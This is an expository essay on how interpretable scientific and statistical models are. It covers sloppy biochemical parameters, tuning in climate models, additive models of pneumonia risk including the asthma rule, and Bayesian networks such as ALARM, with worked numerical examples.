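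An earlier group had picked five experiments, out of more than 160,000 candidates, that should fix all 48 growth-factor parameters to within 10%. In *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) simulated these experiments with a more detailed 70-parameter model, which stood in for the real cell, and then fitted the 48-parameter model to the results. A good fit would have had a total error of about 7,000, but the best they got was 96,000, and the model lost its power to predict. The results of the five experiments depended on reaction details that the smaller model leaves out. So parameters can be poorly constrained because the data never test the parts of a model that are wrong, and experiments that constrain them better may expose those parts.

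Another remedy is to remove what the data can't see. Transtrum and Qiu (2016), in *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, repeatedly found the least certain combination of parameters, pushed it to its limit (a rate going to zero, say, or two rates becoming so fast that only their ratio matters) and simplified the equations accordingly. How far they could go depended on what the model still had to predict. Keeping every protein in the original experiments took 18 parameters, and keeping only the proteins that Brown and colleagues had measured took 12. The response of Erk to both growth factors took 6, and its response to EGF alone took 4. If only the general shape of that last response matters, two equations are enough:

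dErk/dt = θ1 × EGF − P × Erk

dP/dt = θ2 × Erk

In the small model, EGF switches Erk on. Active Erk builds up P, which represents a protein further along the network, and P switches Erk off. This makes it easy to see why the response to EGF is brief. The two parameters also keep their link to the biochemistry, since θ1 is an explicit formula in more than a dozen of the original constants. The small model is easier to read than the original, but it can't be used to study NGF or any of the proteins that were dropped.

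### Physics and tuning in a climate model

A general circulation model, which simulates the planet's atmosphere and oceans, has several million lines of code, according to Jebeile and Crucifix's *Multi model ensembles in climate science* (2020). *Futures of climate modeling* describes how such models began with the physics of air and water and grew to include ice, land and chemistry.

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into cells, often about 100 kilometres across, and calculates in short time steps how air, water and heat move between them. The equations come from physics, and modellers don't adjust laws such as the conservation of energy to get a better match with measurements. But most clouds are far smaller than a cell, so the model can't compute them individually. It uses formulas to estimate, for instance, how much of a cell clouds cover, given its average humidity. These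 formulas contain numbers, such as the humidity at which clouds start to form, that observations fix only loosely. Modellers tune these numbers, adjusting them until the whole model matches measurements such as the balance between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it sends back to space.

The simplest climate model of all has one equation, and it shows both why clouds matter and what tuning can hide:

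340 × (1 − a) = e × σT⁴

Sunlight brings in 340 watts per square metre on average. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect a fraction a of it, about 0.30, which leaves 238 watts. The surface radiates σT⁴, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸). At the average temperature of about 288 K, or 15 °C, this is 390 watts. The greenhouse effect lets only a fraction e of that escape, and we tune e to 238/390 = 0.61 so that the outgoing radiation equals the absorbed sunlight.

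Suppose the clouds in the model are slightly too bright, so that a is 0.31. The modelled planet is then about one degree too cold. Lowering e to 0.60 restores 288 K, so the model gives the right temperature again but now contains two errors. Modellers would catch the cloud error because satellites measure reflected sunlight. A full climate model has many more places where one error can offset another, and many of them can't be checked against a separate measurement.

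### Whether anyone can trace a result to a part

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 2004 that many simulations are opaque because they take too many steps for a person to inspect (recounted in Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). Beisbart (2021) thinks this is too narrow and counts a method as opaque if it resists understanding for any reason. Beisbart's definition seems better, since a computer adding a billion numbers also takes too many steps to check, but its result isn't mysterious.

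Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that tracing an error in a climate model to its source is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. The parts of the model interact constantly, and modellers tune them together, so errors in one part come to offset errors in another. If a group replaces its cloud formula with a more accurate one, the match to observations may get worse, because some other formula was compensating for the old error. A good or bad match is therefore evidence about the model as a whole. Lenhard and Winsberg also concluded that different models will probably go on giving different forecasts.

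*Fixing high ECS models* concerns equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Several models in the latest international comparison gave values outside the range scientists expected from earlier models, and the reason was hard to find.

Modellers have two main ways to find out what produces a climate model's behaviour. One is to switch a process off, for example by holding the clouds fixed while the planet warms, and compare runs with and without it. The other is to build a hierarchy of models, from the single equation above, through a column of air or a planet covered in water, up to the full model, and see at which level a behaviour first appears.

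Switching off parts of the model has a complication that simple arithmetic can show. If doubling carbon dioxide adds 4 watts per square metre, and the planet sheds 3.2 watts more for each degree it warms, then it warms by 4/3.2 = 1.25 degrees. Warming also adds water vapour to the air, which traps heat, and changes the clouds. In this example, vapour cuts the 3.2 by 1.2 and clouds cut it by 0.5 (round numbers for illustration).

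| Processes switched on | Warming |
|---|---|
| neither | 4/3.2 = 1.25 degrees |
| clouds only | 4/2.7 = 1.48 degrees |
| vapour only | 4/2.0 = 2.00 degrees |
| both | 4/1.5 = 2.67 degrees |

Adding clouds to the bare planet adds 0.23 degrees of warming, while removing them from the full one reduces the warming by 0.67. Clouds therefore have no single share of the warming, and to that extent Lenhard and Winsberg are right. But the 0.5 watts per degree is the same in both cases, so modellers can compare that number between models to find which ones have unusual clouds. It is harder to trace this number to one constant in one formula.

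O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, notes that scientists do diagnose errors in these models, and suggests that they rely on a working knowledge of the models' behaviour, which they may not be able to put into words. If so, experienced modellers have an understanding that a newcomer would not gain from reading the code. Gelens and colleagues similarly attribute the difficulty of understanding large models more to missing analysis than to size. Simulations of a cell's skeleton can contain hundreds of thousands of filaments and still be understandable, because a handful of measurable parameters govern them all and researchers can map what each parameter does. *For a Pluralism of Climate Modelling Strategies* (2024) argues for spreading research money over several kinds of climate model, instead of spending most of it on making the largest ones larger,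 as happens now.

### Components learned from data

*Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025) describes how some groups now replace the tuned formulas with machine learning. Researchers run a simulation with cells small enough to resolve much of what the coarse model misses, then train a learner, often a neural network, to estimate the effect of the small-scale processes from the quantities that the coarse model tracks. They then add the trained component to the coarse model, alongside the equations from physics. The result is a grey box, like the bioreactor model.

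It makes the parts harder to interpret. A modeller can say what the humidity threshold for cloud formation means, but no single weight in the network has such a meaning. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) uses Humphreys's term for this, representational opacity, and adds that the quantities a network constructs may mean nothing to scientists in the field. The loss is smaller than it looks, though, because once modellers have tuned the threshold to balance the planet's heat, it also compensates for errors elsewhere in the model and no longer describes only when clouds form.

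Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists can rely on an opaque method without examining its inner workings, as long as other methods provide independent checks on its results. Weather forecasters can check their predictions against observations every day. There are no such observations for a climate several degrees warmer than today's, so a component trained on the present climate must at least be tested against a fine-grained simulation of the warmer one.

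## A pneumonia risk model: one curve for each variable

The glucose, cell and climate models began with equations for how a system works. Nobody has such equations for predicting whether a person with pneumonia will survive, but hospitals record what doctors measured when each patient arrived and whether the patient later died. Those records are enough to fit a statistical learner. The usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability.

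### Odds and coefficients

A weighted sum can come out as any number, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Logistic regression gets around this by predicting the log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% risk of death means odds of 0.1/0.9 = 0.111, or one to nine. The natural logarithm of the odds can take any value, and it is zero at a 50% risk. The model is

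log-odds = b0 + b1x1 + ... + bnxn

The x's are inputs, such as a patient's age, or 1 if the patient has cancer and 0 if not. Fitting the model determines the b's, called coefficients.

Adding to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds. If the coefficient on cancer is 0.7 (an invented figure), cancer multiplies the odds of death by e^0.7, or about 2. A patient who would otherwise have a 10% risk goes from odds of 0.111 to 0.224, which is a risk of 0.224/1.224, or about 18%. The same coefficient takes a 1% risk to 2% and a 50% risk to 67%. It always multiplies the odds by the same factor, but its effect on the probability depends on the patient's other inputs. The coefficient compares two patients who differ in cancer but match on every other input in the model, so its meaning also depends on which other inputs the analyst included.

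### From a weight to a curve

Logistic regression assumes that one more year of age adds the same amount to the log-odds at 30 as at 80. An additive model drops this assumption and gives each input its own curve:

log-odds = b0 + f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn)

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, and *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) calls it the simplest and most common additive model in wide use.

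Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani invented additive models in the 1980s. Räz describes one way of fitting them, called backfitting. The algorithm starts with rough guesses for all the curves and adjusts the first to fit the data while holding the others fixed. It then adjusts each of the others in the same way, using the curves already improved, and repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing. Hastie and Tibshirani's curves were smooth. Many later methods use steps instead, and *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes how they divide each input into ranges, give each range one value, and penalize every step to keep the curves simple. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built their curves from many small decision trees, each using a single input.

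Fitting does not determine the height of each curve, because raising the whole age curve by 1 and lowering the whole blood-pressure curve by 1 leaves every prediction the same. Caruana and colleagues set the heights by shifting each curve until its average over the training patients was zero, with b0 representing the average risk. Values above zero on a curve then raise a patient's risk and values below zero lower it. With three or more possible outcomes, the shapes of the curves are ambiguous too, because the model computes a score for each outcome, and adding the same curve to every score changes none of the probabilities. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) gives a toy example in which all three curves can rise, or all can fall, while the probability of one outcome steadily rises and those of the other two fall.

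With two outcomes, the curves are easy to use. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, the age curve is at −0.27 log-odds up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The baseline is about −2.2, a risk of 10%. If a patient's other curves add up to zero, the risk is 7.8% at age 40 (log-odds −2.47) and 13.6% at 86 (−1.85). A fever above 41.5 °C adds 1 to the log-odds, which raises the older patient's total to −0.85, a risk of 30%. As *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) points out, the graphs describe exactly how the model computes its prediction.

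### The asthma rule

In the 1990s a project at the University of Pittsburgh aimed to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight learners, including logistic regression, a neural network with about 600 weights and a program that derived IF-THEN rules. The data came from 14,199 patients in 78 American hospitals, and about 11% of the patients had died. The team trained the learners on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

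Each model selected the patients it rated most likely to survive, and the team counted how many of them had died. When the models selected about 30% of the patients, all had an error rate below 1.5%. Whether they selected 10% or 60%, no model's error rate was more than one percentage point higher than another's. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a study would need about 450,000 patients on average to detect a difference between logistic regression and the other models.

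The network's advantage over readable models seemed larger on a second dataset, with 1,601 patients for training and 686 for testing, but it was small. The standard score here is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports 0.863 for the best neural network, 0.851 for a set of 35 rules and 0.774 for logistic regression. The rules were not significantly worse than the network. Caruana and colleagues cite the gap between the network and the regression as a wide margin, but the same regression had scored 0.828 with only 1,200 training patients, and the 2005 paper suggests that its method of choosing inputs may have caused the drop.

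The rule learner produced rules that a doctor could check. For example, one rule in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5. Caruana, who had worked on the original project, and his colleagues report that the program also learned that patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

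Pneumonia patients with asthma really did have a below-average risk of death, although doctors would expect the opposite. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to lower their risk that far. The rule that asthma lowers risk was therefore correct for predicting deaths in hospital, but it was dangerous as advice about whom to send home, because patients sent home would lose the care that kept their risk low.

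The 1997 paper had explicitly assumed that a patient very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home, and that assumption failed here. The team needed it because their records covered only patients admitted to hospital. A trial that sent patients home at random would have supplied the missing evidence, but the team considered it unethical because some of those sent home would have been severely ill.

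The team could have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they decided against using it because they could not tell what else it had learned. If hospitals also treat pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have known. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could change its asthma coefficient from negative to positive or to zero.

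### The same error as an editable curve

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the same 14,199 patients, with the same split into training and test sets. The model had one term for each of 46 inputs. A second version added ten terms for pairs of inputs, each shown as a coloured map. In the map for age and cancer, risk among patients with cancer is highest for the youngest, while among the others it rises with age. The team also tried the method on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, using 195,901 patients for training and 3,956 inputs.

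| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct each other's errors) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable models did as well as the opaque ones, or nearly as well, on both problems. Caruana and colleagues did not run a neural network on these data, but they report that the original project's network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia patients, roughly the same margin as the additive models.

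The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph showing a lower risk for patients with asthma. An analyst can delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Since each graph averages zero, deleting one does not bias the predictions overall. A doctor has to choose the height of a redrawn graph, because the data contain too few asthma patients who went without intensive care to estimate it. The analyst should edit the finished model rather than drop asthma from the inputs and refit it, because wheezing and chronic lung disease often accompany asthma and could take over part of its false benefit.

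Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. The researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern. This favours graphs, but it also weakens the argument for choosing logistic regression in the 1990s. Being able to inspect a model protects patients only if somebody does so and recognises what is wrong, which is easier for asthma than for a less familiar condition.

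The heart rate graph exposed a quirk in the data. The records listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients because the database used zero for both normal and missing readings. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range for nearly all healthy people. The curve still passes through this range, but no data support its height there.

### Two ways to grasp a model

Additive models are readable because they are based on weighted sums. Decision trees are readable too, but Räz argues that people understand them differently from weighted sums. In a weighted sum, a given change in one input always has the same effect on the output, so a reader who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. In logistic regression, this holds for the log-odds but not for the probability. A tree sorts patients into groups and gives each group one prediction. A reader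 can't infer its prediction for women of 40 from its prediction for men over 80 with low blood pressure, and so has to start with the whole diagram and work down to the groups.

Räz looked for a mathematical property that would make both kinds of model readable and found none. Small trees are generally neither linear nor smooth, and their predictions can jump up and down. The only functions in both families are constants, which give every patient the same risk. Räz therefore agrees with Lipton that interpretability is not a single quality, but argues that we can still state clearly what it consists of for each kind of model.

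Weighted sums and trees both become harder to understand as they grow. A weighted sum gets harder to follow with each weighted input, while a tree can stay readable with hundreds of inputs available if it splits on only a few. But a tree that keeps growing can match any finite set of data exactly, and by then its diagram is useless to a reader. A later section reports experiments on whether people can use even a small weighted sum.

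In an additive model, as in a weighted sum, each variable contributes separately, but its effect need not be uniform, so we can't infer the shape of the age curve at 80 from its shape at 40. Räz therefore sees trade-offs with no natural common scale for weighing them. A tree allows only simple interactions between inputs, while an additive model allows almost any curve for each input but no interactions. It is hard to see how a single ranking could settle which is clearer.

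The way a model is written also affects how interpretable it is. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* notes that an additive model with stepped curves can be turned into a decision tree that makes the same predictions. Three inputs with five steps each need 15 numbers as curves but up to 125 groups as a tree. With 46 inputs of two steps each, the tree could need 2^46 groups, or about 70 trillion. The tree is smaller if branches end once the remaining curves cannot change the answer, but the curves are still the better notation here. Banks use a simpler notation, the scorecard, in which an applicant collects points for each characteristic and the total determines the decision. According to *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025), additive models match these scorecards, which are common in credit risk.

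Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmission has 4,456 terms, far too many to survey. Its individual predictions are easier to interpret, because a program can sort the terms by how much each adds to one patient's score. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from the total number of hospital stays and the numbers in the past 12, six and three months. Together they added 1.11 to the log-odds, which triples the odds. This is a good summary of why the model rated the patient so high. But a stay last month counts in all four inputs, so how the 1.11 is divided among them means very little.

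### Coefficients that change sign

Overlapping inputs are common in medical data. Suppose two blood tests nearly always give the same result, and their weights should add up to 0.7. The model can put 0.7 on one test and nothing on the other, 0.35 on each, or 1.4 on one and −0.7 on the other. The predictions are almost identical, but in the last version a bad result on the second test appears to protect the patient. As with the two decaying substances, the data determine the sum but barely constrain the difference. Cooper and colleagues faced this problem in the 2005 study, where many measurements appeared both as a number and as a category. When both versions predicted the outcome, the regression kept only one.

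A sign can also flip because the model leaves something out, as with vaccination in Lipton's flu example. The asthma case, with invented patients, puts numbers on this:

| Patients | Treatment | Number | Deaths | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with asthma | ordinary ward | 110 | 20 | 18.2% |
| with asthma | intensive care | 1,008 | 36 | 3.6% |
| without asthma | ordinary ward | 9,000 | 900 | 10.0% |
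| without asthma | intensive care | 990 | 18 | 1.8% |

Of 1,118 patients with asthma, 56 died (5.0%), compared with 918 of 9,990 others (9.2%). A logistic regression with asthma as its only input therefore gives asthma a coefficient of −0.65, which roughly halves the odds of death. If we add treatment as a second input, the coefficient becomes +0.69, because asthma doubles the odds of death both on the ward and in intensive care. Both coefficients are correct for the same data. The −0.65 is the right number for forecasting deaths under the hospitals' usual practice, and the +0.69 is the one a doctor needs when deciding whether a patient with asthma can safely go home.

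In this made-up case, one extra column solves the problem. In practice, a doctor deciding on admission does not yet know the treatment, and other differences between the groups may be missing from the records. Caruana and colleagues warn that their graphs show correlations, and that refitting the model with inputs added or removed would change the remaining graphs. More complicated learners have the same problem, and a later section describes a glucose network that learned the wrong effect of insulin.

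### Equally accurate models with different curves

The fitting method also affects the curves, even with the same inputs and the same patients. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) fitted generalized additive models (GAMs) to ten datasets with several algorithms. The four best algorithms had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their curves could lead a reader to opposite conclusions.

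In one case, three algorithms used the records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. One built its curves from small trees, choosing the most useful input at each step, and showed no effect of race. Another fitted smooth curves and showed a strong effect. The three also disagreed about length of stay, which made no difference to predicted risk in one model and raised it steeply in another. All three had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, so accuracy gives no reason to believe one over the others.

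Chang and colleagues trace the missing race effect to the greedy choice of inputs. If other inputs carry much of the same information as race, the algorithm uses them first, leaving little for race to explain. The effect is still in the predictions, but the graph for race is flat, so someone checking the model for bias would wrongly clear it. An algorithm that takes the inputs in turn attributes part of the effect to each. Chang and colleagues prefer this for finding bias, but concede that there is no easy way to judge which version is closer to the real causes.

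Chang and colleagues also compared the algorithms on data from 24,508 intensive-care patients. One input measured how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood. Doctors seldom order this test for healthier patients, and the missing values had been filled in with the average, 332. Tree-based curves showed a sudden drop in risk at exactly 332. The smooth method could not fit such a sudden drop, so it bent the curve between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range. For blood pressure, the tree-based curves dipped near 175, 200 and 225. They attribute these dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively once their pressure passes one of these round numbers.

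That explanation is plausible, but another of their experiments weakens it. They used a smooth model of the same patients to generate artificial outcomes, then fitted the other algorithms to those outcomes. The true curve was now known and had no jumps, but the tree-based methods still produced an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Some of the detail in a tree-based curve can therefore come from the algorithm.

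This matters for the pneumonia model, whose curves also came from trees. Its age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and the change in health insurance may explain the jump at 67, but they find the one at 86 harder to explain. They computed the graph's error bars by refitting the model to 100 random resamples of the patients. These measure how much the curve depends on which patients were in the data, but every refit used the same algorithm, so the bars cannot show whether the algorithm itself tends to produce jumps. Caruana and colleagues suggest fitting the model to a fresh sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists, but that test has the same limit. A smooth method would not settle the matter either, because it would flatten even a real jump. A more direct check would be to compare patients just below and just above 67 for differences in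 insurance or in how long they waited before seeking treatment.

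## Bayesian models: a hospital alarm network and a Gaussian process that describes itself

The pneumonia models estimate a patient's risk from measurements. Doctors often need to reason the other way, from a symptom or a reading to its likely cause. Bayesian models do this with Bayes' rule, which uses new data to revise the probability of something unknown. The unknown may be a parameter of a glucose model, a diagnosis or, in a Gaussian process, a whole curve.

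### Two causes and one alarm

Suppose an alarm sounds whenever fault A or fault B is present. A Bayesian network for this has one arrow from A to the alarm and one from B to the alarm, plus a probability table for each variable. The tables for A and B each hold one number, the probability of that fault, which is 0.1. The alarm's table has four rows, one for each combination of faults. The probability that the alarm sounds is 0 in the row with no faults and 1 in the others.

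No arrow joins A and B, so they are independent, and learning about one fault alone does not change the probability of the other. In 1,000 typical days, both faults occur on 10, A alone on 90, B alone on 90 and neither on 810. The alarm sounds on the 190 days with at least one fault, and A is present on 100 of them, so hearing the alarm raises the probability of A from 0.1 to 100/190 = 0.53. If an engineer then confirms fault B, the probability of A falls back to 0.1, because A is present on 10 of the 100 days with B. If the engineer instead rules B out, A is certain.

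Researchers call this fall explaining away. Fault B fully accounts for the alarm, so the alarm is no longer evidence for A.

People tend to underestimate this effect. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) used the judgments of 48 students about stories in which either of two causes could produce the same outcome. When told that the outcome had occurred, the students rated one cause as only about 0.1 less probable when the other was present than when it was absent. In the alarm example, the same difference is 0.9. The stories gave no probabilities, though, so there was no correct answer, and a student who suspected a third cause could reasonably arrive at a small difference. Most of the more than 20 language models tested showed a larger difference. Dettki and colleagues suggest that people allow for causes that nobody mentioned, while the models keep closer to the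 stated rule.

Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, did supply numbers, for three fictional mosquitoes that spread a fever. For each kind, there was a 70% chance that an infected mosquito had bitten a given person. Such a bite caused fever 90% of the time for the Reb mosquito, 50% for the Mar and 10% for the Murb. If someone has the fever, the probability of a Mar bite is 75%, and learning that a Reb also bit them lowers it to 71%. Asked about this case and its mirror image, 37 people chose "lower" in only 35% of answers, about what guessing among three options would give. But if a Reb did not bite the person, the probability of a Mar bite rises to 95%, and two-thirds of answers to questions of that kind gave the right direction. Cruz and colleagues suspect that people miss changes too small to matter to them, and a drop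 from 75% to 71% would seldom change a decision.

### The ALARM network

ALARM (A Logical Alarm Reduction Mechanism) is a Bayesian network for monitoring patients. Ingo Beinlich, Gregory Cooper and two colleagues published it in 1989. Hebrew University's collection of networks lists it as the work of medical experts, intended for intensive care. It has 37 variables: 8 diagnoses, 16 findings such as monitor readings, and 13 variables in between. The network has 46 arrows between them, and its tables hold 509 separate probabilities. A single table covering every combination of the 37 variables would need 2^37 entries, about 137 billion, even if each variable had only two values.

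A network needs so few numbers because each table covers only a variable and its direct causes. In ALARM, the direct causes of blood pressure are the heart's output and the resistance of the blood vessels. Each can be low, normal or high, so the table has nine rows. A cardiologist can check that the row for low output and low resistance makes low pressure very likely, and correct it if necessary without changing the rest of the network. The table for adrenaline and related stress hormones is harder to check because it covers four causes in 54 rows, and few doctors would have a separate opinion about each row.

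Readings from several monitors are harder to reason about. ALARM includes three measurements of heart rate. Interference from an electric scalpel can disturb two of them, but not the one from the blood-pressure cuff. In a simplified version that matches the alarm example, a monitor shows a fast heart rate if the heart really is fast (fault A) or if the scalpel interferes (fault B). This happens on 190 of 1,000 occasions. The cuff, which we assume is right 90% of the time, now shows a normal rate. It does so wrongly on 10 of the 100 occasions with a fast heart and correctly on 81 of the 90 without one. The probability of a fast heart therefore falls from 0.53 to 10/91 = 0.11. Interference is present on 82 of those 91 occasions, so its probability rises from 0.53 to 0.90, although no arrow connects the scalpel to the cuff.

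In ALARM itself, the revision spreads further. A normal heart rate makes a surge of stress hormones less likely, which makes light anaesthesia and low blood oxygen less likely. The new probability of low blood oxygen then changes others, such as the probability that blood is passing through the lungs without picking up oxygen. Software can calculate all the new probabilities together, but no single table explains any of them. A doctor who agrees with all 509 numbers may still be unable to see why a diagnosis has gone from 5% to 40%. ALARM is therefore decomposable, because its parts stand for things in the body, but nobody could simulate it at the bedside.

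### Putting a network's reasoning into words

Most early attempts to explain Bayesian networks used pictures, according to *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language* (Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter, 2020). In a survey of 20 people, *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021) found that more of them got insight from the network diagram than from any of the explanations, and that a table confused them most. But the diagram shows only which variables are connected, not how strongly a particular piece of evidence counted.

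*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that describes in words how evidence changes a Bayesian network's conclusions. The program finds the paths along which evidence reaches the variable of interest and calculates how much each path changes that variable's odds. If the combined effect of two paths differs from the product of their separate effects, as happens in explaining away, the program presents them as one argument. It then fills in sentence templates. For a patient with an abnormal X-ray and no tuberculosis, it writes that the X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" much more likely, which in the absence of tuberculosis makes lung cancer much more likely.

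The strength words are crude. "Strongly" covers any change in the log-odds between 1 and 10. Starting from a 10% risk, an increase of 1 raises the risk to 23% and an increase of 9 raises it to 99.9%.

The arguments also match the network only approximately. Sevilla and colleagues ran 200 random queries on each of seven networks, the largest being ALARM, and compared the combined effect of the arguments with a standard calculation. The average error in the probability was between 0.07 and 0.14, and the program tended to overstate the evidence, but it ranked the probabilities in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.92 or more. Its running time grew so quickly that they recommend it for networks of around 20 variables, about half the size of ALARM.

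They tested the explanations on 25 people, mostly computer scientists and engineers, using an eight-variable network of lung diseases, and discarded four sets of answers. Participants rated how well each text helped them understand the change in probability, on a scale of 1 to 5. The new method scored 4.1, a plain statement of the probability before and after scored 3.24, and an older method that sorts the evidence into supporting and opposing facts scored 3.15.

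Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín later tried the method on 124 members of the public in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, starting with a short introduction and a quiz. About 85% knew that evidence can work against the direction of the arrows, but only 65% could pick out an example of a variable. The introduction left out reasoning from one cause to another because the team thought it too hard for the public, but the cases that followed relied on it. In one case, a car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical bill was around $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Most participants found this clear but wanted an explanation, and most agreed that the one they got helped them understand and increased their trust. Several noticed that the text described changes as weak while the diagram showed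 large ones.

The ratings come from the 88 people left after the team excluded some participants, including everyone who made more than one mistake in the quiz. Both studies also asked people whether they felt they understood, but neither tested whether they could predict the network's answer in a new case. An explanation could get high trust ratings because it overstates the evidence.

Language models write more natural explanations, but they may get the probabilities wrong. Keppens, in *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, gave GPT-5.4 four small networks from forensic science. For each, Keppens asked how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if innocent. One network covered traces passed between suspect and victim in both directions. The correct ratio was 18, given that a matching trace had already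 been found on the suspect. In nearly half of 100 attempts, the model answered about 390, the ratio without that earlier finding. A typical wrong answer came with a fluent but false argument that the earlier finding made no difference. When Keppens supplied exact probabilities from conventional software, every answer was correct.

Another of the networks gives a surprising example of explaining away. When a juror learns after a "not guilty" verdict that the defendant has committed earlier offences, guilt becomes less likely in this network, with a ratio of 0.66. Guilty people are charged mainly because there is hard evidence against them. There is rarely such evidence against innocent people, so an innocent defendant is more likely to be in court because of past offences. Among those acquitted, 17% of the innocent and 11% of the guilty have earlier offences. Given only the probabilities,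 the language model mostly restated them. When Keppens added the messages passed between neighbouring tables during the calculation, the model often described the two competing explanations for the charge.

In *ANCHOR* (2026), a language model also builds the Bayesian model, proposing the relevant factors and their probabilities before ordinary arithmetic produces the answer. An auditor can follow these steps, but any factor the language model invents enters the calculation along with the sound ones.

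### Which way the arrows point

Experts drew ALARM's arrows. An algorithm can also choose arrows from records, but the records often fit both directions of an arrow equally well. For example, in a network of just fault A and the alarm, with the arrow from A to the alarm, A's table holds 0.1. The alarm's table holds 1 for days with fault A and 0.1 for days without it, because fault B may be present. Multiplying these gives both on 10% of days, the alarm alone on 9% and neither on 81%. With the arrow reversed, the alarm's table holds 0.19, and A's table holds about 0.53 if the alarm sounds and 0 if it does not. The products are the same.

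No number of records of A and the alarm can distinguish these two diagrams. Statisticians call the diagrams Markov equivalent, which means they imply the same independences between variables and can fit exactly the same data.

Either diagram can be used to estimate the probability of A when the alarm sounds, but they give different predictions if someone disconnects the alarm. To calculate the effect of such an action, an analyst deletes the arrows into the variable that was set and keeps everything else. If the arrow runs from A to the alarm, the probability of A stays at 0.1. If the arrow is reversed, a silent alarm means that A has probability 0, so disconnecting the alarm would appear to fix the machine.

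Records of fault B would settle the matter. Faults A and B are independent across all days, but on days when the alarm sounds, ruling out one makes the other certain. Among diagrams with two arrows, only the one with both arrows pointing into the alarm produces this pattern. Explaining away can therefore reveal the direction of an arrow, as long as no unrecorded cause affects the variables.

By the same reasoning, perfect records of all 37 variables in ALARM would fix the direction of 42 of its 46 arrows. The remaining four could point either way. One of them runs from the ventilator's setting to the air it delivers. Anyone who has used a ventilator knows this direction, but the records alone could not establish it. Real hospital records would fix far fewer arrows, because they would lack most of the 13 intermediate variables. Babakov and colleagues therefore advise reading the arrows in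 many networks learned from data as signs of dependence, not as definite causal links, and dependence alone is not enough to tell a doctor what a treatment will do.

### A probability for every curve

A Gaussian process applies Bayes' rule to curves, such as the number of airline passengers over time. It starts from a prior, which makes some curves more probable than others before any data arrive. An analyst sets the prior by choosing a kernel, a formula for how closely the curve's values at two moments are related. The kernel for smooth curves is

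k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

where d is the time between the two moments and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly the relation fades. Suppose ℓ is 10 years, and before measuring anything we expect values around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. We then measure exactly 2 in 1950. The forecast for another year is 2k, with a standard deviation of √(1 − k²):

| Year | k | Forecast | Standard deviation |
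|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 0.20 |
| 1960 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| 1980 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The forecast stays near the measurement at first, then drifts back to 0 as the uncertainty grows. A smooth kernel alone is therefore good at filling gaps between measurements but poor at continuing a trend.

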